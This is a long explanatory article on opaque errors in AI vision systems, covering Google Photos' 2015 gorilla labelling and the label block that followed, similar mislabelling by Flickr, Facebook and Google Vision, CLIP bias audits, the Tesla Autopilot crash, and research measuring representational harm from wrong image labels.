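# Harms from opaque AI errors in image search, facial recognition and autonomous driving

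## What is an opaque AI error, and what kinds of harm can it do?

An opaque AI error is a wrong output from an AI system that the people affected cannot explain. Sometimes the company that built the system cannot explain it either. Many of the best-known examples come from machine vision, in which computers label, compare or react to images.

In 2015 users of Google Photos, an app that stores and labels pictures, found that it had tagged Black people as "gorillas". Google apologised and promised to fix the fault. Police forces use face-recognition software to compare an unknown person's photograph with a collection of known faces, and some of these searches have led officers to innocent people. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on drove into a tractor-trailer near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver.

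### From pixels to scores

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue. A vision model turns these numbers into other numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the products, applies a small fixed rule (such as setting negative results to zero) and passes the results on. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2020) describes how early layers extract edges and simple shapes, and later layers extract larger features that mean something to a person.

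A classifier is a model that assigns one or more labels to an image or part of one. It produces a raw number for each label. A common last step turns these numbers into scores that add up to 1 by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each number, then dividing each result by the total. Raw numbers of 3 for "dog", 2 for "wolf" and 1 for "sofa" become scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the picture shows a goat and the model has no label for goats, the scores still add up to 1 and a wrong label gets the highest score. A high score therefore means only that one label did better than the others on the list. Some photo taggers score each label separately, and face-recognition models produce a similarity score, which is how alike the model rates two faces, not the probability that they belong to the same person.

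A training program sets the weights, rather than a person writing them by hand. It shows the model pictures that people have already labelled, measures how far the model's scores are from the right answers, and shifts the weights slightly to narrow the gap. It repeats this many times.

This is why no line of the code contains a reason for the model's answer. If a bank's old-fashioned software refuses every loan above a certain sum, a programmer can point to the rule in the program. A vision model's code contains instructions to multiply and add, which can be the same whether the model sorts dogs or reads road signs. What the model uses to tell a dog from a wolf is spread across its weights. Atakishiyev and colleagues mention models with more than 50 million adjustable numbers, and are not surprised that people disagree about what such a model has captured. An engineer could print every number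 on the path from the pixels to the wrong label and still find nothing that most people would accept as a reason.

The system treats an output as a match or a detection only if its score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. If a car's detector gives a shape on the road a score of 0.55 for "obstacle", the car brakes when the threshold is 0.5 but drives on when it is 0.6. Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms and raising it causes more misses, so no setting eliminates error. *AI Failures* (Banerjee and Chanda, 2020) describes this trade-off in driverless vehicles, where a car that reacts to many possible threats gives a jerky ride, while one that ignores most of them rides smoothly but may cause a serious accident. Unlike the model's weights, the threshold is a single number that a person picked, usually for a reason they could write down.

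### Where the opacity comes from

In *How the machine thinks*, Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms that classify and rank people and things. Her examples include spam filters and credit scoring, but the distinction also applies fairly easily to computer vision.

One source of opacity is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. Facebook once asked people who had watched a video of Black men whether they wanted to keep seeing videos about primates. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) observed that outsiders could not see how Facebook built and ran the system, or what trade-offs it had considered. This made it hard for them to hold the company accountable and left them unable to recommend a fix.

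Opacity can also come from a lack of technical knowledge. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020) focuses on end users, who are most affected by a neural network's outputs and may not understand the network at all. More information does not necessarily help them. Engineers often use a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that contributed most to the model's result. Atakishiyev and colleagues judge that such a map may help a researcher improve an object-recognition model but does little for a lay person trying to understand why the model misidentified an object.

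The remaining source of opacity is the learned model itself, which stays opaque even to an expert with full access to its files. *DeepXplore* (2017), a paper on testing neural networks, includes a driving network that steered correctly on one road image but into a guardrail on a slightly darker copy. Anyone can see that both images show the same road, but it is much harder to explain how the network's millions of weights made the darkness change its steering.

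A court order can overcome secrecy, and a good expert witness can make up for a judge's lack of training, but neither does much about the system's complexity. Someone wrongly identified by a face search may encounter all three obstacles at once, and may discover one only after overcoming another.

### Event, system and model accounts

An "explanation" of an AI error can mean any of three things, and the labels used for them here are not standard terms. An *event account* describes what the system output and who acted on it. A *system account* identifies the component, setting or design limit that produced the error. A *model account* identifies the learned features that led to the model's output.

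In a hypothetical case, a camera at a car park exit reads number plates, and a woman who has never parked there gets a penalty notice. The operator's log gives a complete event account, showing that the software read a muddy 3 on somebody else's plate as an 8 and that a clerk sent the notice without opening the picture. The operator then discovers that its staff had lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 in November because queues were forming at the barrier. The misread plate had scored 0.64, so under the old setting a person would have checked the picture. The operator now has a system account as well, which is enough for it to cancel the fine and restore the setting. But nobody can say why the model scored that 3 as an 8 when it had read a hundred other muddy plates correctly.

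An error can stay partly opaque even when the model's mistake is reasonably well explained. Suppose the supplier's engineers reproduce the misreading, mask parts of the image one at a time, and find that a bolt head beside the digit shifted the score enough to cause the error. If the operator has wiped its logs, still nobody can tell the woman whether a person ever looked at her case.

Overall accuracy figures do not fill either gap. Otjacques (2017), in *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions*, distinguishes trust in a model, which requires it to behave as expected on new data, from trust in a single output, which requires some explanation of why the input led to that output. A plate reader that is right 999 times in 1,000 may well deserve trust as a model, but its accuracy does not explain the reading that led to the woman's penalty notice.

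### Kinds of harm

Atakishiyev and colleagues remark that a phone app that mixes up two animals causes nothing worse than "a few giggles". But when the same sort of app labels a person as an animal, it can do representational harm, which means depicting a group as lesser, stereotyped or not human, even if no one denies its members anything. An error can also lead to loss of liberty or access, as when police detain someone, a shop turns a customer away or a gate stays locked. It can cause physical injury or death when the output moves a machine or fails to stop one. A single error can do more than one kind of harm, since a person whom police wrongly arrest may also be injured or humiliated.

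Some existing schemes divide harms differently. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, sort consequences into physical, mental, emotional, financial, social and cultural ones. They classify the gorilla label as emotional harm to individuals and social harm to a community, and a fatal Tesla crash as physical harm to a person and financial harm to a company. They have no category for loss of liberty, so they list the false arrest of a man whom systems at Apple misidentified as a thief under "physical", among other categories. Their physical category ranges from inconvenience to loss of life. The scheme is therefore poorly suited to comparing how bad two errors were, since the arrest and the fatal crash share a code.

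### What the opacity adds

Some harms come from the error itself and from how people act on it. They would remain even if the system's maker could fully explain the next morning how the model made the error. A driver killed in a crash would still be dead, and a man arrested by mistake would still have spent the night in a cell. Opacity causes separate harms, mostly before and after the error.

Opacity makes an error harder to detect before it does harm. *FairTest* (2015), which presents a tool for finding unfair associations in software, cites the Google Photos error, which Google's users found, as evidence that such faults are hard to anticipate when a model has many possible outputs. A tester who cannot read the model's rules has to think of an offensive pairing before checking for it. *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* (2019) adds that much of the research on testing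 neural networks looks for failures on individual images, whereas a confusion like the one in Google Photos affects a whole class of them.

Opacity also makes repair uncertain, because a company that cannot find the cause of an error cannot be sure it has removed it. Kayser-Bril reports in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* that an iPhone 8 filed some pictures of Black people under "Animal". A white colleague's children had once received the same label, so the pattern was hard to identify from outside. The Verge's *Tesla didn't fix an Autopilot problem for three years* (2019) reported another Tesla owner's death nearly three years after the Williston crash. Recurrence alone is weak evidence of opacity, though, because a company may know exactly what is wrong and decide that the repair costs too much.

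For the person affected, the greater loss may be the means to contest the output. According to *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), people suspect a bad decision when the decision-maker used an irrelevant or forbidden piece of information, left out an essential one, or decided identically about two markedly different people. To notice any of this, they need some view of the information used or of how other cases were decided. Otjacques notes that Recital 71 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data-protection law, mentions obtaining an explanation of a solely automated decision together with challenging it.

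Opacity also makes responsibility hard to assign. Scott and Yampolskiy call a failure accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and negligent if somebody could have. They class the gorilla label as negligent and the fatal Tesla crash as accidental, but concede that such classifications are partly subjective. They seem bound to be subjective without an explanation of how the system works, since what an engineer should have foreseen depends on which part failed and why.

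### How the gorilla label and the Tesla crash came to share a list

Writers on AI failures have cited these two cases together almost from the start. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, published a timeline of failures that lists the gorilla label under 2015 and the self-driving car that "had a deadly accident" under 2016. They looked for the first occurrence of each mistake that came from the intelligence a system was supposed to display, and they left out hacking and other deliberate causes. They did not select by severity, so an insult, a death and a lost game of Go all qualify.

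TechRepublic's *Top 10 AI failures of 2016* (2016) drew on the list for a general readership and kept the Tesla crash. Otjacques cited the crash and the gorilla label as examples of errors that companies struggle to predict and explain, and noted that it was unclear whether Tesla knew the precise cause of the crash. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, presented the AI Incident Database, a public collection of real-world failures, and thanked Yampolskiy among those who had gathered material for it. The database now lists the gorilla label as Incident 16, and its page on Joshua Brown, the driver who died at Williston, lists the crash as Incident 52. The collection held 874 incidents by January 2025, according to *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) names it as one of two prominent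 databases of its kind that are still actively maintained.

McGregor modelled his database on aviation's, but the two draw on different sources. The aviation database he describes contains flight-log data and the findings of expert investigators, while his database indexes articles from the popular, trade and academic press. Journalists can usually establish what a system produced and who was hurt, but they seldom have the access needed to explain an error at the level of the system or model.

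Later accounts can then add the missing cause. In June 2016 Tesla wrote, as quoted in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, that neither the driver nor Autopilot had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. A year later, *DeepXplore* said that Autopilot had failed to recognise the trailer as an obstacle because of its colour and high ride height. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives Tesla's statement as saying that the vision system classified the side of the trailer as bright sky. The sentence Tesla published in 2016 makes no claim about how the model processed the image.

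## Why did Google Photos label Black people as gorillas, and was the fault repaired?

Google released Google Photos as a separate app in May 2015. On 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer in Brooklyn, was scrolling through his photos and saw that the app had recognised his brother's graduation. But it had labelled a series of concert pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015) gives Alciné's own account.

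Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter and asked what sort of sample images Google had collected to get such a result, according to The Telegraph's *Google Photos labels black people as 'gorillas'* (2015). In another post, he wrote that the app mislabeled only his pictures with one friend. CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* reported that Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief architect of social products, replied about two hours after the screenshot was posted and asked for permission to examine the data in Alciné's account to find out how the error happened.

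Google's first fix did not work, according to USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015), so the company stopped the app from giving any picture the gorilla label. WNYC reported that Google resolved the complaint in 14 hours. A Google spokeswoman said the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry". ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) described the removal of the label as a measure "for the time being".

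Zunger also promised longer-term work on recognizing dark-skinned faces better and taking care with certain words when labeling photos of people, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*. Alciné replied that he understood how such a thing happens, and that his problem was more with why.

### The explanations and the evidence for them

Anyone can reconstruct the events from these posts and reports, but the cause is harder to establish. Google seems never to have published what it found in Alciné's account, and the available explanations come from Zunger's posts and from former employees who spoke to a newspaper eight years later.

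The best-known explanation is that the training data contained too few Black people. Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology gave this explanation in The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). Training reduces a model's average error over all its pictures. If only 1 in 200 of the pictures of people shows someone with dark skin (an invented figure), a model can get every one of those wrong and still be right about people 99.5% of the time. If nearly all the dark faces in the collection belong to gorillas, a dark face also becomes a useful clue for "gorilla".

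The published evidence for this is thin. It comes from two unnamed former employees, though they were in a position to know. Nobody outside Google has seen a count of the training pictures, or a comparison between the original model and one trained on a better mix. PetaPixel attributes the admission to Google, but its article draws on the Times report, which attributes it to the former employees. Google's spokesman told the Times only that the company had improved its technology by working with experts and "diversifying our image datasets".

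The shortage of Black faces in the training data also leaves some things unexplained. Alciné's skin was the same colour in the pictures that the app labelled correctly, so something else about the concert pictures must have mattered too, such as the lighting, the pose or his friend's face. Zunger also said at the time that Google had had problems with people of all races being labelled as dogs, and the shortage can hardly explain why white people were mislabelled.

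Zunger pointed to obscured faces and to the different contrast processing that different skin tones and lighting require. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* adds low picture resolution. A camera usually sets its exposure for a whole scene, so in a dim hall the pixels of a dark face may all have nearly the same low values, leaving very little contrast for the model's edge-detecting layers to pick up. This explanation would fit pictures from a concert well, but Google published no test of it. It could have simply brightened copies of the same pictures step by step and noted where the label changed. Poor contrast and scarce training data could both have contributed, since a model trained on few dark faces in good light will have been trained on even fewer in bad light.

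Another explanation is inadequate testing. The former employees told the Times that Google had not asked enough of its staff to try the feature before release. Some commentators linked this to the makeup of the staff. USA Today reported that African Americans made up 2% of Google's workforce, and quoted the journalist Charles Pulliam-Moore, who thought that hiring more engineers of colour would make such errors rarer. A larger and more varied group of testers would probably have found the fault sooner, since Alciné found it by looking at his own pictures. But inadequate testing explains only how the error reached the public, not why the model made it.

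A common training rule penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the score it gave to the correct label. If the correct label is "person" and it gets a score of 0.3, the penalty is about 1.2, whether the rest of the score went to "statue" or to "gorilla". Such a rule does not penalise a mistake more for being insulting unless an engineer deliberately adds that distinction. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told WNYC that people would have to tell the machine why specific mistakes are wrong, and that this would take thousands or millions of examples. Zunger's remark about words that need care suggests that Google had come to a similar view.

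So the public has part of a system account, resting mostly on the former employees, and no model account at all.

### What deleting the label does

Google can remove a label from its app without correcting the model behind it. Suppose the model scores each label separately and gives one of the concert pictures 0.7 for "gorilla" and 0.2 for "person". Google can add a filter that hides the word "gorilla", but the model's weights stay the same, so it will still give the picture 0.7 for that label. Users no longer see the insult, which is an improvement. But if the threshold for "person" is 0.5, the picture still won't appear in a search for people, and hardly anyone will notice why.

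A correction would have to change the model's scores, for example by retraining it with more and better pictures of dark-skinned people. Google may have done this too, but outsiders cannot check, because the filter would stop both a corrected model and an uncorrected one from displaying the word. The filter also prevents the kind of user complaints that exposed the fault.

For *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), WIRED loaded Google Photos with 40,000 images, many of them of animals, and searched for different species. Searches for pandas and poodles worked, but "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned no results. "Baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" worked well, and capuchin and colobus monkeys appeared as long as the search left out the word "monkey". This pattern suggests that Google had blocked specific words, not that the model was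 unable to recognise primates, and a Google spokesperson confirmed to WIRED that the company was blocking all four terms.

WIRED also uploaded 20 photographs of chimpanzees and gorillas from two ape charities, and found some of them by searching for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo". In another test using more than 10,000 images from facial-recognition research, a search for "African american" returned a grazing antelope, while searches for "black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white photographs. These results show that Google Photos handled words about race poorly, but not whether the model still confused Black people with gorillas, because Google had blocked the one search that would have revealed it.

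Five years later the Times repeated the exercise on a much smaller scale, with 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects, and compared four companies:

| Service | What the Times found in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Google Photos | Found most animals, but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys |
| Apple Photos | Much the same; "gorilla" worked only where the word appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape |
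| Microsoft OneDrive | Found none of the animals the reporters tried |
| Amazon Photos | Returned results for everything, but a search for gorillas brought up many kinds of primate |

Google Photos users could search for baboons and orangutans in 2018, so the block had apparently expanded since then. Google's spokesman, Michael Marconi, confirmed that the company prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape, because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple declined to comment. With only 44 images, the Times could detect a blocked search, because such a search fails every time, but it could not measure how often a model mistakes a person for an ape.

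The software may still have been able to tell apes from other things. When the reporters showed a picture of a gorilla to Google Lens, which searches the web from a photograph, it did not name the animal but returned photographs of other gorillas. Similarly, an iPhone owner reported in *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), a post on Apple's support forum, that a search for "animals" brought up his monkeys but a search for "monkey" did not. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer-vision researcher at Rice University, speculated to the Times that Google and Apple could by then distinguish primates from people but did not want to risk their reputations on it.

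Removing the label only slightly inconveniences most users. Someone who photographed gorillas on safari or at a zoo has to scroll to find the pictures, or guess that a search for "jungle" will find them. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, told the Times that she had favoured removing the label "at least for a while". She argued that few people need to find a gorilla, while one mistake can do great damage.

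Her argument is stronger than it may look, because a very low error rate is hard to demonstrate. If a tester shows a model 10,000 photographs of Black people and it never answers "gorilla", the tester can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000, by the usual rule of thumb (3 divided by the number of trials). In a collection of a billion such photographs, that rate would still allow 300,000 insulting labels. Google could greatly improve its model and still be unable to promise that the error would never return. But the same reasoning would justify keeping the block forever, and in 2015 Google had spoken of longer-term fixes.

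A person familiar with the matter also told The Times that Google ran into the problem again years later, while testing its Nest home-security camera. The camera's software mistook some Black people for animals, and Google hurried to fix this before the product reached users. It is not publicly known whether Nest used any of the same models or training pictures. The episode suggests that the company had learned to look for the error and that the error had not gone away on its own.

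### How things stood in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the WIRED or Times tests since 2023, and Google Photos search has changed in that time. Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance* describes a conversational search that uses Gemini models to narrow down results, and warns that the feature is experimental and may give inaccurate results. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reported complaints that the new search struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo.

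The new search misses other animals too, so its failure to find a monkey may be an ordinary search error rather than an effect of the old block. PhoneArena, a phone-news site, reported that the new search found six of one user's more than 400 bird pictures. It found none of his kookaburras, which the older keyword search used to find.

Google does still seem to block some search words, though. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (August 2026) described a user whose searches for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints" returned nothing in both the classic and the new search, while "hemp" brought up the plants he was looking for. WIRED found the same pattern with "monkey" and "capuchin". The newer evidence is one user's report, and it doesn't show whether the ape words are still blocked.

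Blocking the names of apes does not stop software from labeling people as other animals. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), the photographer William Damien wrote that a search for "dog" on his iPhone returned a black-and-white portrait of his late grandmother, a Ghanaian woman of about 100. He had edited the picture to bring out her dark skin against a white shirt, and suspected that this had caused the error. He could find no way to report the mistake, so the portrait would keep appearing in searches for "dog" unless he deleted it. He noted that the software did not make this mistake with several other pictures of her in his library.

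### Similar errors at Flickr, Facebook and Google Vision

The photo-sharing site Flickr had similar trouble in 2015. It introduced automatic tags a month before Google's error, and USA Today reported that they had identified a Black man and a white woman as apes. Techdirt's later summary mentions only Black people. The white woman's case is relevant to the cause, because a system that sometimes labels anyone as an ape may simply be bad at recognising people. Only a comparison of error rates would show whether it is worse for some groups. Even if the rates were equal, the harm could differ, because the label has a racist history when applied to Black people. *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful AI-generated images, cites research in which the association between Black people and apes influenced social judgments.

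Facebook's "primates" prompt of 2021 came from a different kind of feature, which recommends more videos on a topic. Facebook apologised and switched the feature off. As with Google's label, this stopped the offensive output but did not explain why the system had connected the Black men in the video with primates.

A German non-profit, AlgorithmWatch, came closer to an experiment in April 2020. Its article *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* describes how an image-labelling service that Google sells to other companies labelled pictures of hand-held thermometers, which had become common in the pandemic. The service labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer "gun" and a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device". These were two different photographs, so the angle, the background or the thermometer could have caused the difference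 in labels.

A follow-up removed most of these doubts. It used a single picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, which the service labelled "gun", and a copy with a salmon-coloured overlay on the hand, which it labelled "monocular". Because the pictures differed only in the overlay, the overlay caused the change, provided the service always labels the same picture the same way. Few reports of this kind establish even the cause of a change in label.

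The overlay made the hand lighter, but it also altered the contrast between hand and thermometer and may have flattened the texture of the skin, so it is harder to say which change removed the label. Testing a dark overlay on a light hand, or a green one on both hands, would have helped to separate these possibilities. The size of the effect is also unclear. If the score for "gun" was only just above the threshold, a slight change anywhere in the picture might have removed the label. One picture also cannot show how often the service makes this mistake for dark hands and for light ones.

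Google said its investigation had found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones", with no evidence of systemic bias, but AlgorithmWatch's article gives no figures from it. Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology, tested several images herself and thought the example might be an inaccuracy without a statistical bias, adding that nobody could call the system biased without more rigorous testing. AlgorithmWatch suggested that dark-skinned people had probably appeared more often in violent scenes in the training data. This is a reasonable guess, but the overlay test could not confirm it because it involved changing a picture, not examining the training data.

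Within days the service had stopped returning "gun" for the picture. Google said that it had adjusted the confidence scores, and Kayser-Bril later reported that the service now displayed the label only at high confidence. This fix was milder than the one for gorillas, since the service can still label a gun. However, the service will miss more real guns, and the change gives no reason to think that the model had learned anything new about hands.

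Kayser-Bril's own later test used cartoon characters. Google's service labelled a drawing of dark-skinned characters "Mammals" but did not do so for a version with lighter skin. When he tried other characters, adding a dark overlay was enough in most cases to make the service label them as animals. This repetition makes an accident less likely than in the thermometer case, though he does not say how many drawings he tried, and a model may treat drawings differently from photographs. The possible causes he lists are unbalanced training data, racist tagging by the people who labelled it, and models that engineers did not optimise for fairness. He concedes that nobody can tell which without an independent audit. He also calls the labels a continuation of two centuries of institutional racism rather than a bug, which may be fair as history, but his test could not settle that.

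### Do newer models still do this?

CLIP, a model OpenAI published in 2021, made this kind of error much easier to measure. It learned from 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them on the web, and it converts both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers that it can compare. Because CLIP has no fixed list of labels and no filter to block any, a tester can write any set of labels, including offensive ones, and see which best matches a face.

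Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI tested the company's own model, CLIP, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They ran it on 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by race, gender and age. They added "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan" to the ordinary categories, along with some labels about crime. CLIP put 4.9% of all the faces into one of the non-human categories. The figure was about 14% for Black people and below 8% for every other group.

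CLIP had to choose from a list of labels that included non-human and criminal categories, so the 14% does not measure how often an app would insult its users. When the researchers added the label "child", the same model put far fewer young people in those categories. The gap between groups is more informative, because the list was the same for everyone. Six years after Alciné's post, a leading laboratory's model still classified people as non-human, and did so most often with Black faces.

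In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested whether more training data helps, using 14 CLIP-type models. Some were trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned pictures, and others on a version with 2 billion. The researchers gave the models standardised portraits from the Chicago Face Database and a set of possible labels, which included non-human ones and ones such as "criminal". The models trained on the larger collection were less likely to assign the labels "gorilla", "chimpanzee" or "orangutan".

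In the larger models, the move to 2 billion pictures raised the probability of the label "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men, while in the smaller models it fell by 20% and 47%. More data reduced the error that had embarrassed Google, but in the larger models this came with an increase in the "criminal" error. A photo app's users might never see that error, but a security company's software could act on it. A company that tested only for ape labels would have recorded an improvement and missed the increase.

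An audit of a model's outputs alone cannot show where such associations come from. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labels the people in the smaller of the two training collections and examines whether biases in the data carry over to models. This kind of evidence has been missing for Google Photos since 2015. The labels record gender and race or ethnicity as perceived from visual cues, not how the people would describe themselves. The researchers used small AI models for part of the work, so mistakes in those models could also affect the audit.

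Such a study is possible because LAION-400M is public. Google and Apple have not made public the training pictures behind their photo apps. There seems to be no published figure comparable to CLIP's 14% for the Gemini models that now search Google Photos, so people outside Google do not know whether, or how often, these models would still confuse a Black person with an ape.

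## How much harm does a wrong image label do?

Atakishiyev and colleagues, who study explanations of AI outputs, expected only "a few giggles" from a photo app that mixes up two animals. They add that if such errors are rare, nobody will care or lose confidence in the app. They are probably right about two animals, because a dog can't be offended by the label "wolf" and its owner can ignore the mistake.

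Calling a dog a wolf and calling a Black person an ape usually count equally, both in accuracy figures and in the penalty used in training. On a test of 1,000 pictures, either mistake lowers the model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. A developer could instead assign penalty points to each kind of mistake and compare models by their totals. Suppose the dog mistake gets 1 point and the ape mistake gets 10,000 (both invented figures). A model that makes 500 dog mistakes and no ape mistakes then gets 500 points, while one that makes 50 dog mistakes and one ape mistake gets 10,050. The first model does far better on this measure, although it is much less accurate.

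People have to judge how harmful each wrong label is, because the images don't contain that information. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, point out that labelling a photograph of Black people "gorillas" is demeaning because people have long likened Black people to gorillas to dehumanise them, though neither the word nor the photograph is a problem by itself. The harm therefore depends on both the label and the person it is applied to.

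### How a label can harm a group

Katzman and colleagues use "representational harm" to mean damage to the standing of a whole social group, and they explicitly exclude harm to a particular individual. By this definition, the 2015 gorilla label harmed even Black people who had never opened Google Photos, but Jacky Alciné's distress at seeing it was not a representational harm.

A label demeans a group if it suggests that its members deserve less respect. Besides the gorilla label, Katzman and colleagues give the example of a system that tags a religious group's wedding clothes as "costume". A system stereotypes when it applies an over-general belief about a group, such as by tagging female doctors as "nurse". Stereotyping can happen even when every tag is correct, since some systems tend to tag men with their professions and women with their looks.

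Erasure is a failure to recognise a group or what belongs to it. A system may fail to tag people in hijabs as "person", or it may have tags for Christian objects but none for a menorah. It may also tag a picture of marching suffragists "people", "walking" and "street", which is accurate but leaves out the point of the march.

Misnaming happens when software assigns someone to a group based on their appearance, for example by labeling them with the wrong gender. Katzman and colleagues treat this as a harm to the individual, who loses the chance to say who they are, though a pattern of such errors can also demean or erase a group. They call another group harm reifying. A system with only two gender labels does this by presenting gender as fixed and visible, even if nobody objects to their label.

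Fixing one of these harms can make another worse. Deleting a group's tag prevents the software from misapplying it, but also makes the group harder to find. In 2018, WIRED searched Google Photos for "black woman" and got black-and-white photographs. The app hadn't mislabeled anyone, but it hadn't found any Black women. Katzman and colleagues think the right choice depends partly on what the tags are for. A social media company might delete a risky tag, while the makers of picture descriptions for blind people might accept some wrong tags to avoid leaving people out.

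### What people feel, and what they believe afterwards

Three of the same researchers also worked on experiments that tried to measure how large such harms are. *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) separates two effects of an error. The error may change what people believe about a group or how they treat it, and it may make people feel bad. All the experiments concerned gender and objects in photo search.

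The researchers first asked 80 people in the United States which of 80 everyday objects Americans associate with women or with men. Only 13 objects, such as handbags for women and ties for men, struck more than half of the people asked about them as stereotypical. Earlier research had counted it as stereotyping when a model wrongly detected forks and spoons in pictures of women and keyboards in pictures of men. But only one person in 26 linked forks with women, and nobody linked spoons with women or keyboards with either sex. A model can therefore make a certain kind of error more often for one group without anyone seeing a stereotype in it.

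To test for changes in belief, Wang and colleagues showed 600 people a made-up page of search results and asked them to imagine that it came from their own phone. One group saw results for "oven", with five correct pictures and three wrong ones that all showed women. A second group saw men in the wrong pictures. A third group saw the same pictures as the first, but with the search word "bowl". The five correct pictures matched both search words because they showed both an oven and a bowl. A repeat of the experiment used hair dryers and toothbrushes.

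The participants then tagged and captioned new pictures. They also judged whether men or women more often use ovens and run the home, rated women's warmth and competence, and answered questions about sexist attitudes. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour.

This is decent evidence against a large immediate effect, but weak evidence against a small one. Even with all 600 people pooled into three groups of about 200, the test would reliably detect only a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations or more. The page also marked each picture "In image" or "Not in image", so participants knew which results were mistakes and had little reason to be influenced by them. Wang and colleagues suspect that any effects are too diffuse and slow to show up in one sitting.

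Effects on people's feelings were easier to detect. In one experiment, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found different errors, from 0 to 9. In another, 300 people used the same scale to rate how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed they felt about errors involving a wider range of objects. The table gives the average difference in points between errors that reinforce a stereotype (an oven wrongly detected with a woman) and either neutral errors (a bowl with a woman) or errors that go against a stereotype (an oven with a man).

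| Stereotype-reinforcing errors compared with | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral errors, 100 people | +1.06 | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Errors against a stereotype, 100 people | +0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Neutral errors, 300 people | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| Errors against a stereotype, 300 people | +0.25 | −0.34 |

The women consistently rated the stereotyped errors as worse, by up to about one point. The men in the larger experiment minded more when an error went against a stereotype, mainly because of errors about things people wear, such as lipstick wrongly detected on a man. Wang and colleagues suggest that anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people may explain the men's reactions, and argue that, if so, developers should give those reactions less weight.

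If that is right, a developer cannot simply weight errors by their average ratings, because somebody has to decide whose discomfort counts. Wang and colleagues also doubt that raising the threshold for certain labels, as Google did for "gun", is enough in general, because the harm depends on who is in the picture as well as on the label.

The ratings may be biased, because people who judge several kinds of error in a row and are asked directly about harm may guess what the researcher is looking for. The errors were also mild, since none of them labeled the woman herself as an oven. Wang and colleagues say they do not know whether their findings extend to race, and only 9 of the 100 raters and 32 of the 300 identified as Black. The experiments therefore provide very little evidence about how much the gorilla label hurts.

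### Skewed results without a wrong label

A search page can mislead people even if every picture on it is correctly labelled. If a search for "engineer" returns 95 men and 5 women, all of them may be engineers, but the page still gives a false idea of the profession. Users can't spot the skew unless they already know the true proportion.

For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson collected Google's top 100 pictures for each of a range of jobs in July 2013. For 45 of those jobs, they compared the share of women in the pictures with US employment figures. They estimated that if half the workers in a job were women, about 45% of the pictures would show women. They could not tell whether this gap came from the pictures available on the web or from Google's ranking of them.

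Kay and colleagues then tested whether such pages change people's estimates. Participants guessed what percentage of workers in a job were women. Two weeks later they saw a page of eight pictures, with the proportion of women set by the researchers, and immediately guessed again. In a statistical model of the second guess, the proportion on the page had a coefficient of 0.07 and the person's first guess had a coefficient of 0.80. Replacing a page of only men with a page of only women would therefore raise the estimate by about 7 percentage points. The skew the researchers had found, 45% instead of 50%, would lower it by only about a third of a percentage point.

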